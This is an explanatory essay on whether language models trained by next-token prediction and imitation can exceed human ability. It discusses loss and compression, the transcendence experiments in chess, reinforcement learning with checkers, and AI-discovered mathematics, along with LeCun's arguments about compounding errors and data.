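# Can next-token prediction and imitation of humans produce superhuman AI?

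## Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it. Its main component is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train the network on a very large body of text, mostly written by people, by adjusting the numbers so that the words that actually came next become more probable. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants start this way and then go through further training. Researchers disagree about whether learning to predict human writing can produce anything superhuman, meaning better than the best human at a stated task. Part of their disagreement is about how hard the prediction task is.

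### Tokens, log loss and sampling

Language models predict text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Next-token prediction means training the model to give a high probability to the token that does come next. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, is next-token prediction on a very large body of text. A base model is a model that has been pretrained but not trained further.

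Training needs a penalty for poor predictions. The standard one is the log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. For a token x_t that follows the tokens x_1 to x_(t−1),

loss = −log₂ p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Two cases show the scale:

- The true token had probability 1/2: loss = −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit.
- The true token had probability 1/100: loss = −log₂(1/100) ≈ 6.6 bits.

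Pretraining lowers the average loss over the whole text. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that a token's loss is also the minimum number of bits needed to store it for a reader who has the same model, so a better predictor is a better compressor. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. An average loss of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8, the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

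The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If half of all writers continue a sentence with one word and half with another, the best prediction gives each word a probability of one half, for an average loss of 1 bit. The loss can be lower only if the earlier text helps show which kind of writer wrote it.

To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This is called autoregressive generation. The temperature setting controls the draw. At temperature one the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and at lower temperatures it favours the most probable tokens more strongly.

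### The copy and the original

The intuitive argument for a ceiling follows from that last step. At temperature one, a perfect predictor would write what the people in its data write, in the same proportions and including their mistakes, so it would be no better than they are.

In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, whether next-token prediction could surpass human performance. Sutskever granted that on the surface a system that learns to predict people "can only copy people". But he argued that the statistics of text result from people's thoughts, feelings, ideas and ways of doing things, so a network has to model that underlying reality to predict the next token well enough. Such a network could then extrapolate if asked, "What would a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability do?" Perhaps no such person exists, but Sutskever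 saw a good chance that the network could work out how one would behave from the data of ordinary people. He expected this to hold "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

The first step has more support than the second. Pretraining tests the first at every token, since a network that misjudges what lies behind the text has a higher loss. It never tests the second, because the data contain no text by the imaginary genius that could correct a bad guess about what one would write. The data do contain a great deal of fiction in which ordinary authors write the lines of brilliant characters, so a network could answer Sutskever's question with an average novelist's idea of wisdom without increasing its training loss.

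By November 2025, Sutskever was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence, and had become less enthusiastic about pretraining. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, another interview with Patel, he still thought pretraining had great strengths, because the data are plentiful and nobody has to think hard about what to include. But the data are finite, and he did not believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, yet knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that the models make. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". He did not withdraw his 2023 argument, but its second step relies on the models' ability to generalize, which he now considered weak.

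The record since then is mixed. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models back to GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell substantially by GPT-6.2. The flat stretch fits Sutskever's account. The later drop does not look like pretraining petering out, though he had allowed for it by mentioning a different pretraining recipe as one way forward.

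### The writer multiplies, the predictor factors

Sutskever's argument relies on imagining a person more capable than those in the data. In April 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that even predicting real people can require more than human ability, because a predictor may need more intelligence than whoever or whatever generated the text.

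His simplest example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. Suppose the writer picks 83 and 97, multiplies them, and puts down "8051, 83, 97", with the smaller prime always first. That took one multiplication. The predictor meets the numbers in the order of the page, so it has to put a probability on 83 when it has seen only 8051. Treat each number as a single token:

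- A predictor that has picked up only that two-digit primes come next might spread its probability evenly over all 21 of them. Its loss is log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits.
- A predictor with a sense of size can do better. The smaller factor cannot exceed the square root of 8051, about 89.7, and cannot be less than 8051 ÷ 97 = 83. That leaves 83 and 89, and a loss of 1 bit.
- A predictor that carries out the division finds that 83 goes into 8051 and 89 does not. Its loss is close to zero.

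So the loss keeps falling until the predictor actually factors the number. This is easy with four digits. When the primes are several hundred digits long, an ordinary computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but recovering them from the product is so hard that much of the encryption on the internet has long relied on it. The order matters, because if the writer had put the primes first and the product last, the predictor would only have to multiply. Yudkowsky makes the same point with hashes, which are short codes that are easy to compute from a text but very hard to turn back into it. A page that gives the hash before the text is easy to write but nearly impossible to predict.

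Lists of primes are rare, but Yudkowsky thinks that a good deal of ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write, because the writer only has to record what happened. A scientist runs an experiment and then reports the results, whereas a predictor that has read up to the results section must work them out without running anything. News stories are similar. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), from the newsletter AGI Friday, gives a medical example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease that they do not understand. They need only record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later spiked a fever. To predict the fever reliably, and not just because coughs and fevers often appear together, a predictor needs something like a theory of the disease.

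Predicting text can also be harder because writers have more time. People can spend hours drafting and revising, and the finished text doesn't show that work. The network has to predict each token within a fixed number of computing steps, which Yudkowsky loosely put at 200 for GPT-4. Training therefore rewards a network that can produce on the fly a rap battle that took a person an hour to write.

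Then there are mistakes. Someone who writes that 7 × 8 is 54 does so without trying. To predict the 54, an outsider has to know this person's arithmetic well enough to tell that a slip is coming and which slip it will be. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays a person and guesses each error that person will make. She need not be error-prone herself. (He also infers that a system built for such a task would probably not think as people do.)

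However skilled the actress is, the audience still hears the error. Likewise, a sample from a perfect predictor of casual conversation reads like casual conversation, however much ability the prediction takes. With the prime list, by contrast, a model given a product continues with factors that the writer could not have found from the product alone. Superhuman prediction therefore leads to superhuman output when a hard answer follows its question in the text. Elsewhere the ability can stay hidden, and Sutskever's question about the wise person is one attempt to elicit it.

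### What the loss rewards and what a network attains

Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that the task of these models is harder than being a human. Readers of the post disputed this. One reviewer objected that the task of being a human isn't capped at human intelligence either, since cleverer people do better at it. Others defended a narrower claim about incentives, that a network which already predicts as well as a person would still lower its loss by becoming more capable. The narrower claim is enough to defeat the simple form of the copy argument, because it means that training on human-written data does not limit the objective to human-level ability.

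This does not mean that any given network will exceed the human level. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post observed that we can infer little from the minimum of a loss function about the loss a particular system can reach. Yudkowsky concedes this for his own first example, saying that GPT obviously will not predict primes of significant size.

Learning to factor would improve a network's predictions very little on average. Suppose that one token in a million is a factor in a list like the one above, and that learning to factor saves 4.4 bits each time. The average saving is then 0.0000044 bits per token. Predicting punctuation slightly better, so as to save a hundredth of a bit on every tenth token, saves 0.001 bits per token, over two hundred times as much. A network with limited size and data will therefore learn the punctuation first. Training also works by small improvements, and although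 factoring four-digit products has useful intermediate stages, factoring very large ones has few, because knowing only the size of the factors hardly helps to find them.

Researchers can forecast a model's average loss, which falls along a power law as developers increase the size of the network, the data and the computing power. *Scaling Laws for LLM Based Data Compression* starts from this relation. Researchers cannot tell from the curve which skills will appear at which loss. According to figures from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, which overfeed.news listed in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-4 was at about 0.91 on the company's scale, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. When the figures came out, Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities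 would appear at which point on the scale.

### People against small models

Neural networks surpassed people at predicting the next token some time ago, even with models that would now be considered tiny. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, compared the two using two online games. In the first, 60 people read random passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and guessed the most likely next token at each point before seeing the right answer. Over 18,530 guesses, the players were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 56% on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, a model more than a thousand times smaller, beat every player. Practice did not seem to help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and their final accuracy was between 26% and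 32%.

Guessing the top token is not quite what the loss measures, so the second game estimated human perplexity. No one can state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens. The researchers instead showed 54 players a passage and two candidates, one the true next token and the other a product of GPT-2 small, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. Such answers reveal how many times likelier a player thinks one token is than another. Because all probabilities add up to one, these ratios fix the probability of the true token:

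h(y) = 1 / Σ_x r(x, y)

Here h(y) is the player's probability for the true token y, and r(x, y) is how many times more likely the player thinks token x is than y. If the ratios for the whole vocabulary, including y, add up to 5, the player in effect gave y a probability of 1/5. A weighted sample of the other tokens gives an estimate of the full sum. People did worse than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, on this measure too.

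The second result is less reliable. The method assumes that all players share one set of probabilities, and some players found the scoring hard to follow. A person who is bad at estimating probabilities will also seem bad at predicting text. The first game avoids these problems, but people are not used to thinking in word-pieces. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They still thought it very unlikely that even the best humans could beat substantially larger models.

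People write far more coherently than GPT-2, but writing and predicting require different skills. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to estimate how likely each plausible one is. Any clue that shifts the odds improves the prediction, even if it has no bearing on whether the text makes sense. Broad knowledge also helps, and predicting web pages may require more of it than a person can remember. A small network can gain enough of these minor advantages to predict better than people on average and still be unable to follow an argument from one paragraph to the next.

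Capability can also rise with no gain in prediction. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a general capability index as 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, meaning it predicts text better, but scores only 137, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's figures.

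Better prediction still accounts for a good share of the progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) studied reasoning models with published weights. Among models whose base models predicted text equally well, capability scores rose over time about half as fast as they did for the best published-weight reasoning models overall (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). Ivanov was unsure whether the same holds for the leading closed models.

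## How a model can outperform the people it learned from

The argument that a copy cannot beat the original assumes that the model writes what people write, in the same proportions. Lowering the temperature breaks that assumption. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when this lets a model score higher on a task than the best of the people or programs that produced its training data, and tests the idea on chess. The paper calls this effect transcendence. It doesn't require superhuman ability, since the data may come from weak players.

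### Averages and votes

Suppose that k experts produced the data. In a situation x, expert i gives the answer y with probability f_i(y | x), and every answer earns some reward. If all the experts contribute equally in every situation, a perfect predictor learns their average:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ_i f_i(y | x)

At temperature one, the model answers with exactly these probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards. If three players would score 40, 50 and 60 points, the model's expected score is 50. The average cannot exceed the best expert's reward, which proves the copy argument under these assumptions.

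To apply a temperature τ below one, the program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches one.

Take three chess players in a position with one good move. Each finds it half the time and otherwise plays a favourite mistake, which is different for each player. The average then gives the good move a probability of 1/2 and each of the three mistakes 1/6. The model's chance of playing the good move depends on the temperature:

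- τ = 1: 1/2, the same as each player.
- τ = 1/2: 3/4, because squaring turns 1/2 and 1/6 into 1/4 and 1/36.
- τ = 1/4: 27/28, or about 96%.
- τ close to 0: practically 1.

The low-temperature model in effect takes a majority vote among the players, and the good move wins because the votes for mistakes are split. If all three players instead make the same mistake half the time, the average is 1/2 for the good move and 1/2 for the mistake, and no temperature can break the tie. If they make that mistake slightly more often, say 51% of the time, a model near temperature zero always plays it and does worse than any of them.

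Zhang and colleagues prove that the vote can also let a model outperform a single expert who is usually right and otherwise answers at random, because random errors rarely coincide.

### Chess learned from weak players

The researchers trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next token in games from the chess site Lichess. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. Each game was plain text listing the moves and the result, with no board, rules or player ratings. To rate each network, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

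At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 played at around 1500, but the network capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. Most of the benefit came from a few positions. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that the vote removes many of the blunders.

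Zhang and colleagues think the strongest network failed to improve because its data were less diverse. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but random mistakes don't fully account for the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. In positions that came up more than 100 times, moves did vary less in the higher-rated data. The explanation is plausible, though the evidence comes from three datasets and mostly from positions near the start or end of the game.

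Counting votes explains only part of the result. After about move 15, nearly every position is new, so the data contain no moves to count as votes. The network has to estimate what players like those in the data would do there, and the resulting vote is useful only if the estimate is good.

The level of play was still modest. With a tenth of a second per move, Stockfish is rated about 1550 at level 1 and about 2140 at level 5. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

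### Denoising, selection and generalization

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call the voting effect "skill denoising" and add two other ways for a model to outperform its sources, "skill selection" and "skill generalization". To test all three, they took a network of real facts from Wikidata, replaced the names with fictional ones, and gave each simulated expert part of the network. They then trained a language model on short paragraphs generated by the experts and tested it on completing statements such as "The capital of this country is ...".

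In the skill denoising experiment, each expert knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers at temperature one, its accuracy was close to a single expert's.

Voting fails when most people share a misconception, but skill selection can still work because people write more about what they know. A lawyer who is always right about law and always wrong about cryptography would score 50% on a test covering both subjects equally, as would a cryptographer with the opposite strengths. But if the lawyer wrote 90% of the texts about law and the cryptographer 90% of those about cryptography, a perfect imitator of the texts would score 90%, even at temperature one. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that every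 expert contributes equally to every question. Abreu and colleagues divided their facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of as little as 1% of the whole. With enough experts who mostly kept to their own areas, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

In both cases, at least one source already had the right answer. In skill generalization, the model answers a question that none of its sources could. One expert might know who a person's mother is, and another might know where that woman was born, but neither knows the two-step fact of where the person's mother was born. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model on the separate facts, along with 80,000 two-step facts that each fell within a single expert's knowledge. They then asked it for two-step facts that required combining different experts' knowledge.

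The model got 34% right, against 20% for a simple guessing rule. More varied wording in the training paragraphs raised this to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate step (chain of thought) raised it to over 60%. The researchers point out that writing the step down turns generalization back into selection, because some expert knew each separate fact.

Of the three, only skill generalization could produce knowledge that no source had. It is the closest experimental analogue to Sutskever's idea that a model could extrapolate to a person more capable than any in its data, though combining two facts is a very small version of that. Abreu and colleagues also mention "skill discovery", which their framework does not cover.

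In mathematics, a model could in principle prove many new results by combining known facts, since a proof is a chain of steps from things already known. But errors accumulate. If each step had a 60% chance of being right, a ten-step chain would be right about 0.6% of the time. To get further, a model needs a way to tell which chains are sound.

### Training with a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is one way a model can outperform the people it learned from. Developers give the model a problem and have it make many attempts. A program checks each attempt, for example by running code against tests or by passing a proof to a proof checker such as Lean. Training then makes the successful attempts more probable. This doesn't require a human-written solution, and an answer that no human would have given earns the full reward if it passes the check.

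Reinforcement learning can create new ability. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, far surpassed Stockfish, as Zhang and colleagues note. But chess is a favourable case, because one side usually wins even when both players are beginners, which gives the program something to learn from. With a hard proof, every attempt may fail. RLVR can reinforce a success that comes once in a thousand attempts, but a model that succeeds once in 10^50 attempts will practically never produce a success to reinforce.

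Researchers disagree about whether RLVR creates abilities or only brings out those the model gained in pretraining. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks language models get their abilities almost entirely from pretraining. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026), he cites three 2025 papers that play down RLVR's role (Yue et al.; Karan and Du; Venhoff et al.). A commenter replied that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, so such findings may not hold for long.

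Repeated attempts can help show whether RLVR created an ability or made an existing one more reliable. Suppose a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time before RLVR and 30% of the time after. The earlier model has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts, and a more than 99% chance in 5,000. In that case, RLVR has made an existing ability more reliable. If the earlier model's chance per attempt were one in 10^20, no feasible number of attempts would find the solution, and it would be fair to say that RLVR had created the ability. The difference between these cases is one of degree, and it may vary from problem to problem.

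GPT-4o and o3 have similar pretraining losses but very different capability scores. Reinforcement learning should raise scores under either view, so this comparison does not show which view is correct.

### Bits of selection

Byrnes illustrates his view with numbers in *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025). He imagines asking a model for a difficult proof and guesses its chance of getting it right after each stage of training. He calls the example "somewhat-made-up". The gain from each stage in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one:

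| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10^−50 | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156 bits |
| After training on human or AI ratings of answers | 1% | 3.3 bits |
| After RLVR | 30% | 4.9 bits |

Pretraining contributes 156 bits and all later training about 8. Byrnes concludes that later training mostly favours some of the behaviour patterns learned in pretraining over others. He adds that it changes the network's weights much less than pretraining does. As he understands it, RLVR uses most of its computing power to generate attempts and makes relatively few updates. He allows that this may stop being true if developers scale RLVR far enough.

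Measuring the gain in bits credits pretraining with much that has little to do with mathematics. A program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about one chance in 10^50 of producing a given string of eleven tokens. A full proof is far longer, so Byrnes's starting figure is, if anything, much too high. But most of the gain over random tokens comes from writing grammatical English and sensible notation, which a worthless proof can also contain.

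Bits are also a poor guide to usefulness. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and further training raises the chance of getting each one right from 90% to 99%. The chance of finishing the whole task without an error rises from 12% to 82%, a gain of less than 3 bits. If a checker is available, Byrnes's 8 bits reduce the number of attempts needed from roughly 1,000 to three or four. Without a checker, they are the difference between a model that is almost always wrong and one that is right almost a third of the time.

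The split between pretraining and RLVR also depends on the problem. Suppose pretraining raises the chance of finding some much harder proof only to 10^−20, and RLVR then raises it to 1%. Pretraining would account for about 100 bits and RLVR for about 60. RLVR could not achieve this by practising on that problem, because no attempt would succeed, but it might by learning methods on easier ones. Byrnes's numbers are for a proof that a pretrained model can already find now and then, so they don't show what happens with a proof it would practically never find.

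### An algorithm that no person had found

Such proofs now exist. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of conditions, each involving three of them, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". Trying every combination takes up to 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that there is some fixed c above zero for which every 3-SAT algorithm needs 2^(cn) steps. Researchers derived many other results about how hard problems are from this hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

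In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. An internal Claude model found the algorithm's core on October 16 with no human input, and the result has a formal proof in Lean. OpenAI's refutation came out at about the same time. The advance is theoretical. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's version amounts to trying every combination on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

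The result shows that a system built on a language model can find important mathematics that was in none of its sources. Skill selection cannot explain this, because no expert had the answer to select. Denoising cannot explain it either, because a vote among researchers who had built on the hypothesis would have been very unlikely to favour an algorithm that refutes it. Skill generalization explains the result better. The paper's 92 references range from the complexity of tensor networks to octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, which suggests that the model combined ideas from distant fields. But a reference list is weak evidence of how the model reached the result, especially because Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on the presentation afterwards.

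The result cannot be attributed to next-token prediction alone. The model produced 14 million tokens before reaching the core algorithm, roughly the length of a hundred novels, so it could try and abandon many ideas. Anthropic's provenance statement does not describe the model's training, but leading models generally go through extensive reinforcement learning. Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the long search may all have been necessary. Separating their contributions would require giving the base model the same problem and the same number of tokens.

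Another Claude result shows such a search in more detail. According to Anthropic, a staff member asked an unreleased model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, and it tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands, and found a new lower bound. The model made the mathematical choices itself.

The source of a model's ideas is not always so clear. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked on the problem for almost a year with a colleague at Anthropic, and had put drafts into OpenAI's coding tool.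 Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions. OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer the question about training. This makes the proof weaker evidence than the 3-SAT algorithm of what a model can find by itself, though it does not make the proof less correct.

These systems still fail on most hard problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, but its AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given (Fortnow, *Open No More*, 2026). A month later, Fortnow still expected P versus NP, the most famous open question in his field, to need new techniques that AI would not come up with on its own (*Another Step Towards Optiland*, Computational Complexity, 2026). He also admitted that in 2022 he had thought it would be a long time before AI could fill in the details of his proofs, and had not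 imagined that within five years it would be finding the proofs itself.

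## Arguments that imitation has a ceiling

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. He still held this view in late 2026, when AI was already proving important theorems. His best-known argument is about how these models generate text one token at a time.

### Errors that add up

LeCun (2024) put the argument on a slide for a talk at Harvard, where he declared autoregressive language models "doomed". Suppose that each new token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

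P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, this gives:

- 100 tokens: 90%
- 1,000 tokens: 37%
- 10,000 tokens: about 0.005%

Halving the error rate only doubles the length a model can manage. LeCun wrote that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign, and he repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

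The formula is correct if its assumptions hold. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of each other, and no error can be repaired. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). The assumption that no error can be repaired matters most.

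A model trained by imitation may find its errors hard to repair. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a commenter who defended LeCun with an example from chess. Suppose a model writing commentary on a game states that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books rarely contain that kind of mistake, so the model has had little practice in continuing from one. It treats the capture as real, its next moves make less sense, and the text drifts further from anything in the training data. A learner that has only watched an expert has the same problem in any field, because it has never seen how to recover from a mistake the expert wouldn't make. The commenter thought that fixing this would take a collection of model errors and their corrections many times larger than the internet.

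The commenter also gave a more mathematical version of the argument. If a model's text is even slightly less probable per token than real human text, the gap in probability grows exponentially with length. At 0.01 bits per token, a text of 10,000 tokens is 2^100 times less probable than a typical human one. The post's author replied that the model doesn't need to match human text that closely. It only has to make sense, as a new person would without being a clone of anyone. The reply seems right, and it matters especially for superhuman ability, because a proof that no person could have found is also very improbable as human text.

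Another commenter pointed out that models already correct themselves partway through an answer. The chance of being wrong can therefore fall as well as rise. A simple model of this has two states, on track and off track. At each step, a model that is on track goes wrong with probability a, and one that is off track recovers with probability r. Over a long text, the share of time spent on track settles at

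r / (a + r)

If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, once off track, a 20% chance per step of recovering, its chance of being on track levels off at 0.20 / 0.21, or about 95%, and is the same after a thousand steps as after a million. Without recovery, that chance would be about 0.004% after 1,000 steps.

Some errors are permanent, such as when an AI agent deletes the only copy of a file, which no amount of reasoning will recover. LeCun's formula still applies to these errors if e is the probability of making one at each step. In the example above, if one error in a hundred is permanent, e is about 0.01%, and the chance of avoiding all such errors over 10,000 steps is just under 40%.

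Measurements could show which model fits better. Under LeCun's formula, doubling the length squares the success rate, so 90% becomes 81% and then 66%, and the rate keeps falling. In the model with recovery, the success rate levels off. Miranda proposes fitting both models to data from a language model combined with a proof checker, but reports no results.

The long runs behind recent mathematical results fit the formula badly. Claude produced 14 million tokens before it reached the core of its 3-SAT algorithm. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of getting that far without an error would be about one in 10^6,000. Even a 50% chance would require an error rate of no more than about one per 20 million tokens. The model far more likely made many errors and abandoned the ideas they led to. This single success shows that a long text can contain errors and still end in a correct answer, though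 it doesn't show how often such runs fail.

### Failures in training

The compounding-error argument assumes that a model has learned to predict well and then makes errors while generating. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) showed in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that training can also fail to produce a good predictor.

The task uses a star-shaped graph, in which several separate paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The model receives a list of all the links in random order, the central point, and a goal at the end of one path. It has to write the path from the centre to the goal. The path is easy to find backwards, by starting at the goal and following the links to the centre. If the model starts from the centre, it has to guess the first step unless it has looked ahead.

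In training, the network predicts each token with the correct earlier tokens in view, a method called teacher forcing. If it can see the first three points of the path, it can find the fourth by looking up the only link that leads onwards from the third. The network soon learns this shortcut for every point except the first, so it learns nothing about looking ahead from those points. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. To find the first point, the network still has to do the whole backward search. If any part of the search is wrong, the answer is usually wrong, so training has no partial success to build on. Learning to factor very large numbers is difficult for a similar reason.

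The researchers trained a small transformer (the usual type of network for language models), the larger pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, a different type of network. Each learned its 200,000 training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did no better than guessing a path at random, about 50% correct with two paths and 20% with five. When the researchers gave the models a randomly chosen first point, they almost always followed the path from that point to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

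Networks trained to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal, solved the task. The researchers also tried hiding the correct earlier tokens during training, so that the network had to work out the whole path from the graph. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the networks couldn't learn even the training examples.

This is a concrete case of the gap between what the loss rewards and what a network learns. Yudkowsky argued that predicting finished text requires working out what the writer did beforehand. A perfect predictor of these paths would have to look ahead, but the networks learned a shortcut instead. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that something similar happens with novels, where the author must have the backstory in mind before writing the conflict that depends on it.

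The failure depends on the model having to name the first point immediately. A model that can write out its working could trace the path backwards first, and the success with reversed paths suggests that it could learn to do this. A checker would help too, because a model guessing among five paths needs about five attempts. But a problem with ten such choices in a row, and no feedback until the end, has almost ten million combinations.

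### Text and eyesight

LeCun's argument from data doesn't depend on errors. He compares the text a model learns from with what a small child sees. A large model trains on some 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the text publicly available on the internet, according to his figures in a Chinese news report, 杨 (2026), *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. At about three bytes per token, that is roughly 10^14 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

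16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

By the age of four, a child has taken in as much data through the eyes as the language model has from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. The Decoder's report on a debate between LeCun and Adam Brown of Google DeepMind gives the rate of visual input as 20 megabytes a second, but at that rate the child's total would be ten times the 10^14 bytes given in the same article.

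The byte count is the weakest part of this argument. Much of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment earlier, so a byte of vision may be much less informative than a byte of text. Other estimates put the optic nerve's data rate at one to ten megabits a second, which would reduce the child's total to between 7 and 70 trillion bytes. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* adds that the comparison should include blind and deafblind people. Someone blind from birth gets almost none of this visual data and still develops human intelligence. The commenter also notes that leading models train on images as well as text, and LeCun's figure counts only the text.

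The argument is stronger when it is about the kind of data. People rarely write down what everyone can see, such as how a cup moves when someone pushes it. LeCun also points out that children understand gravity and know that hidden objects still exist within a few months, long before they have seen 10^14 bytes. Such early learning suggests a better way of learning more than a larger supply of data. Sutskever similarly complained that models generalize poorly.

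### Predicting video

LeCun thinks the obvious remedy, training on video as well, won't work with the method used for text, because the possible continuations of a video cannot be listed. A language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary can give each token a probability, but a video frame of only 100 by 100 pixels, each with 256 shades of grey, has about 10^24,000 possible versions.

One way around this is to predict a single frame and penalize the squared error of each pixel, but that produces a blur. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right. A pixel in either place it might end up will be covered by the ball (1) or empty (0) with equal probability, so the guess with the lowest average squared error is 0.5. The best prediction therefore shows a half-transparent ball on each side, even though the ball never ends up on both. A token predictor avoids this by giving "left" and "right"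 a probability of one half each.

Modern video generators can avoid the blur by producing one possible future at a time. But LeCun also objects that the world is too noisy for a model to gain an understanding of physics by predicting exact pixels. Most of the detail in a street scene, such as how each leaf moves, is unpredictable and irrelevant to a driver.

His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract description of what comes next. A network called an encoder turns the present scene into a list of numbers, its representation, and does the same for the scene that follows. A second network, the predictor, estimates the later representation from the earlier one. If the system is meant to act, the predictor also receives the action taken. In outline, training reduces

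distance between predictor(encoder(now), action) and encoder(next)

The encoder can omit the leaves and keep the position of the oncoming car. It could also give every scene the same representation, which would make prediction perfect but useless. Training therefore needs an extra term that keeps the representations of different scenes distinct.

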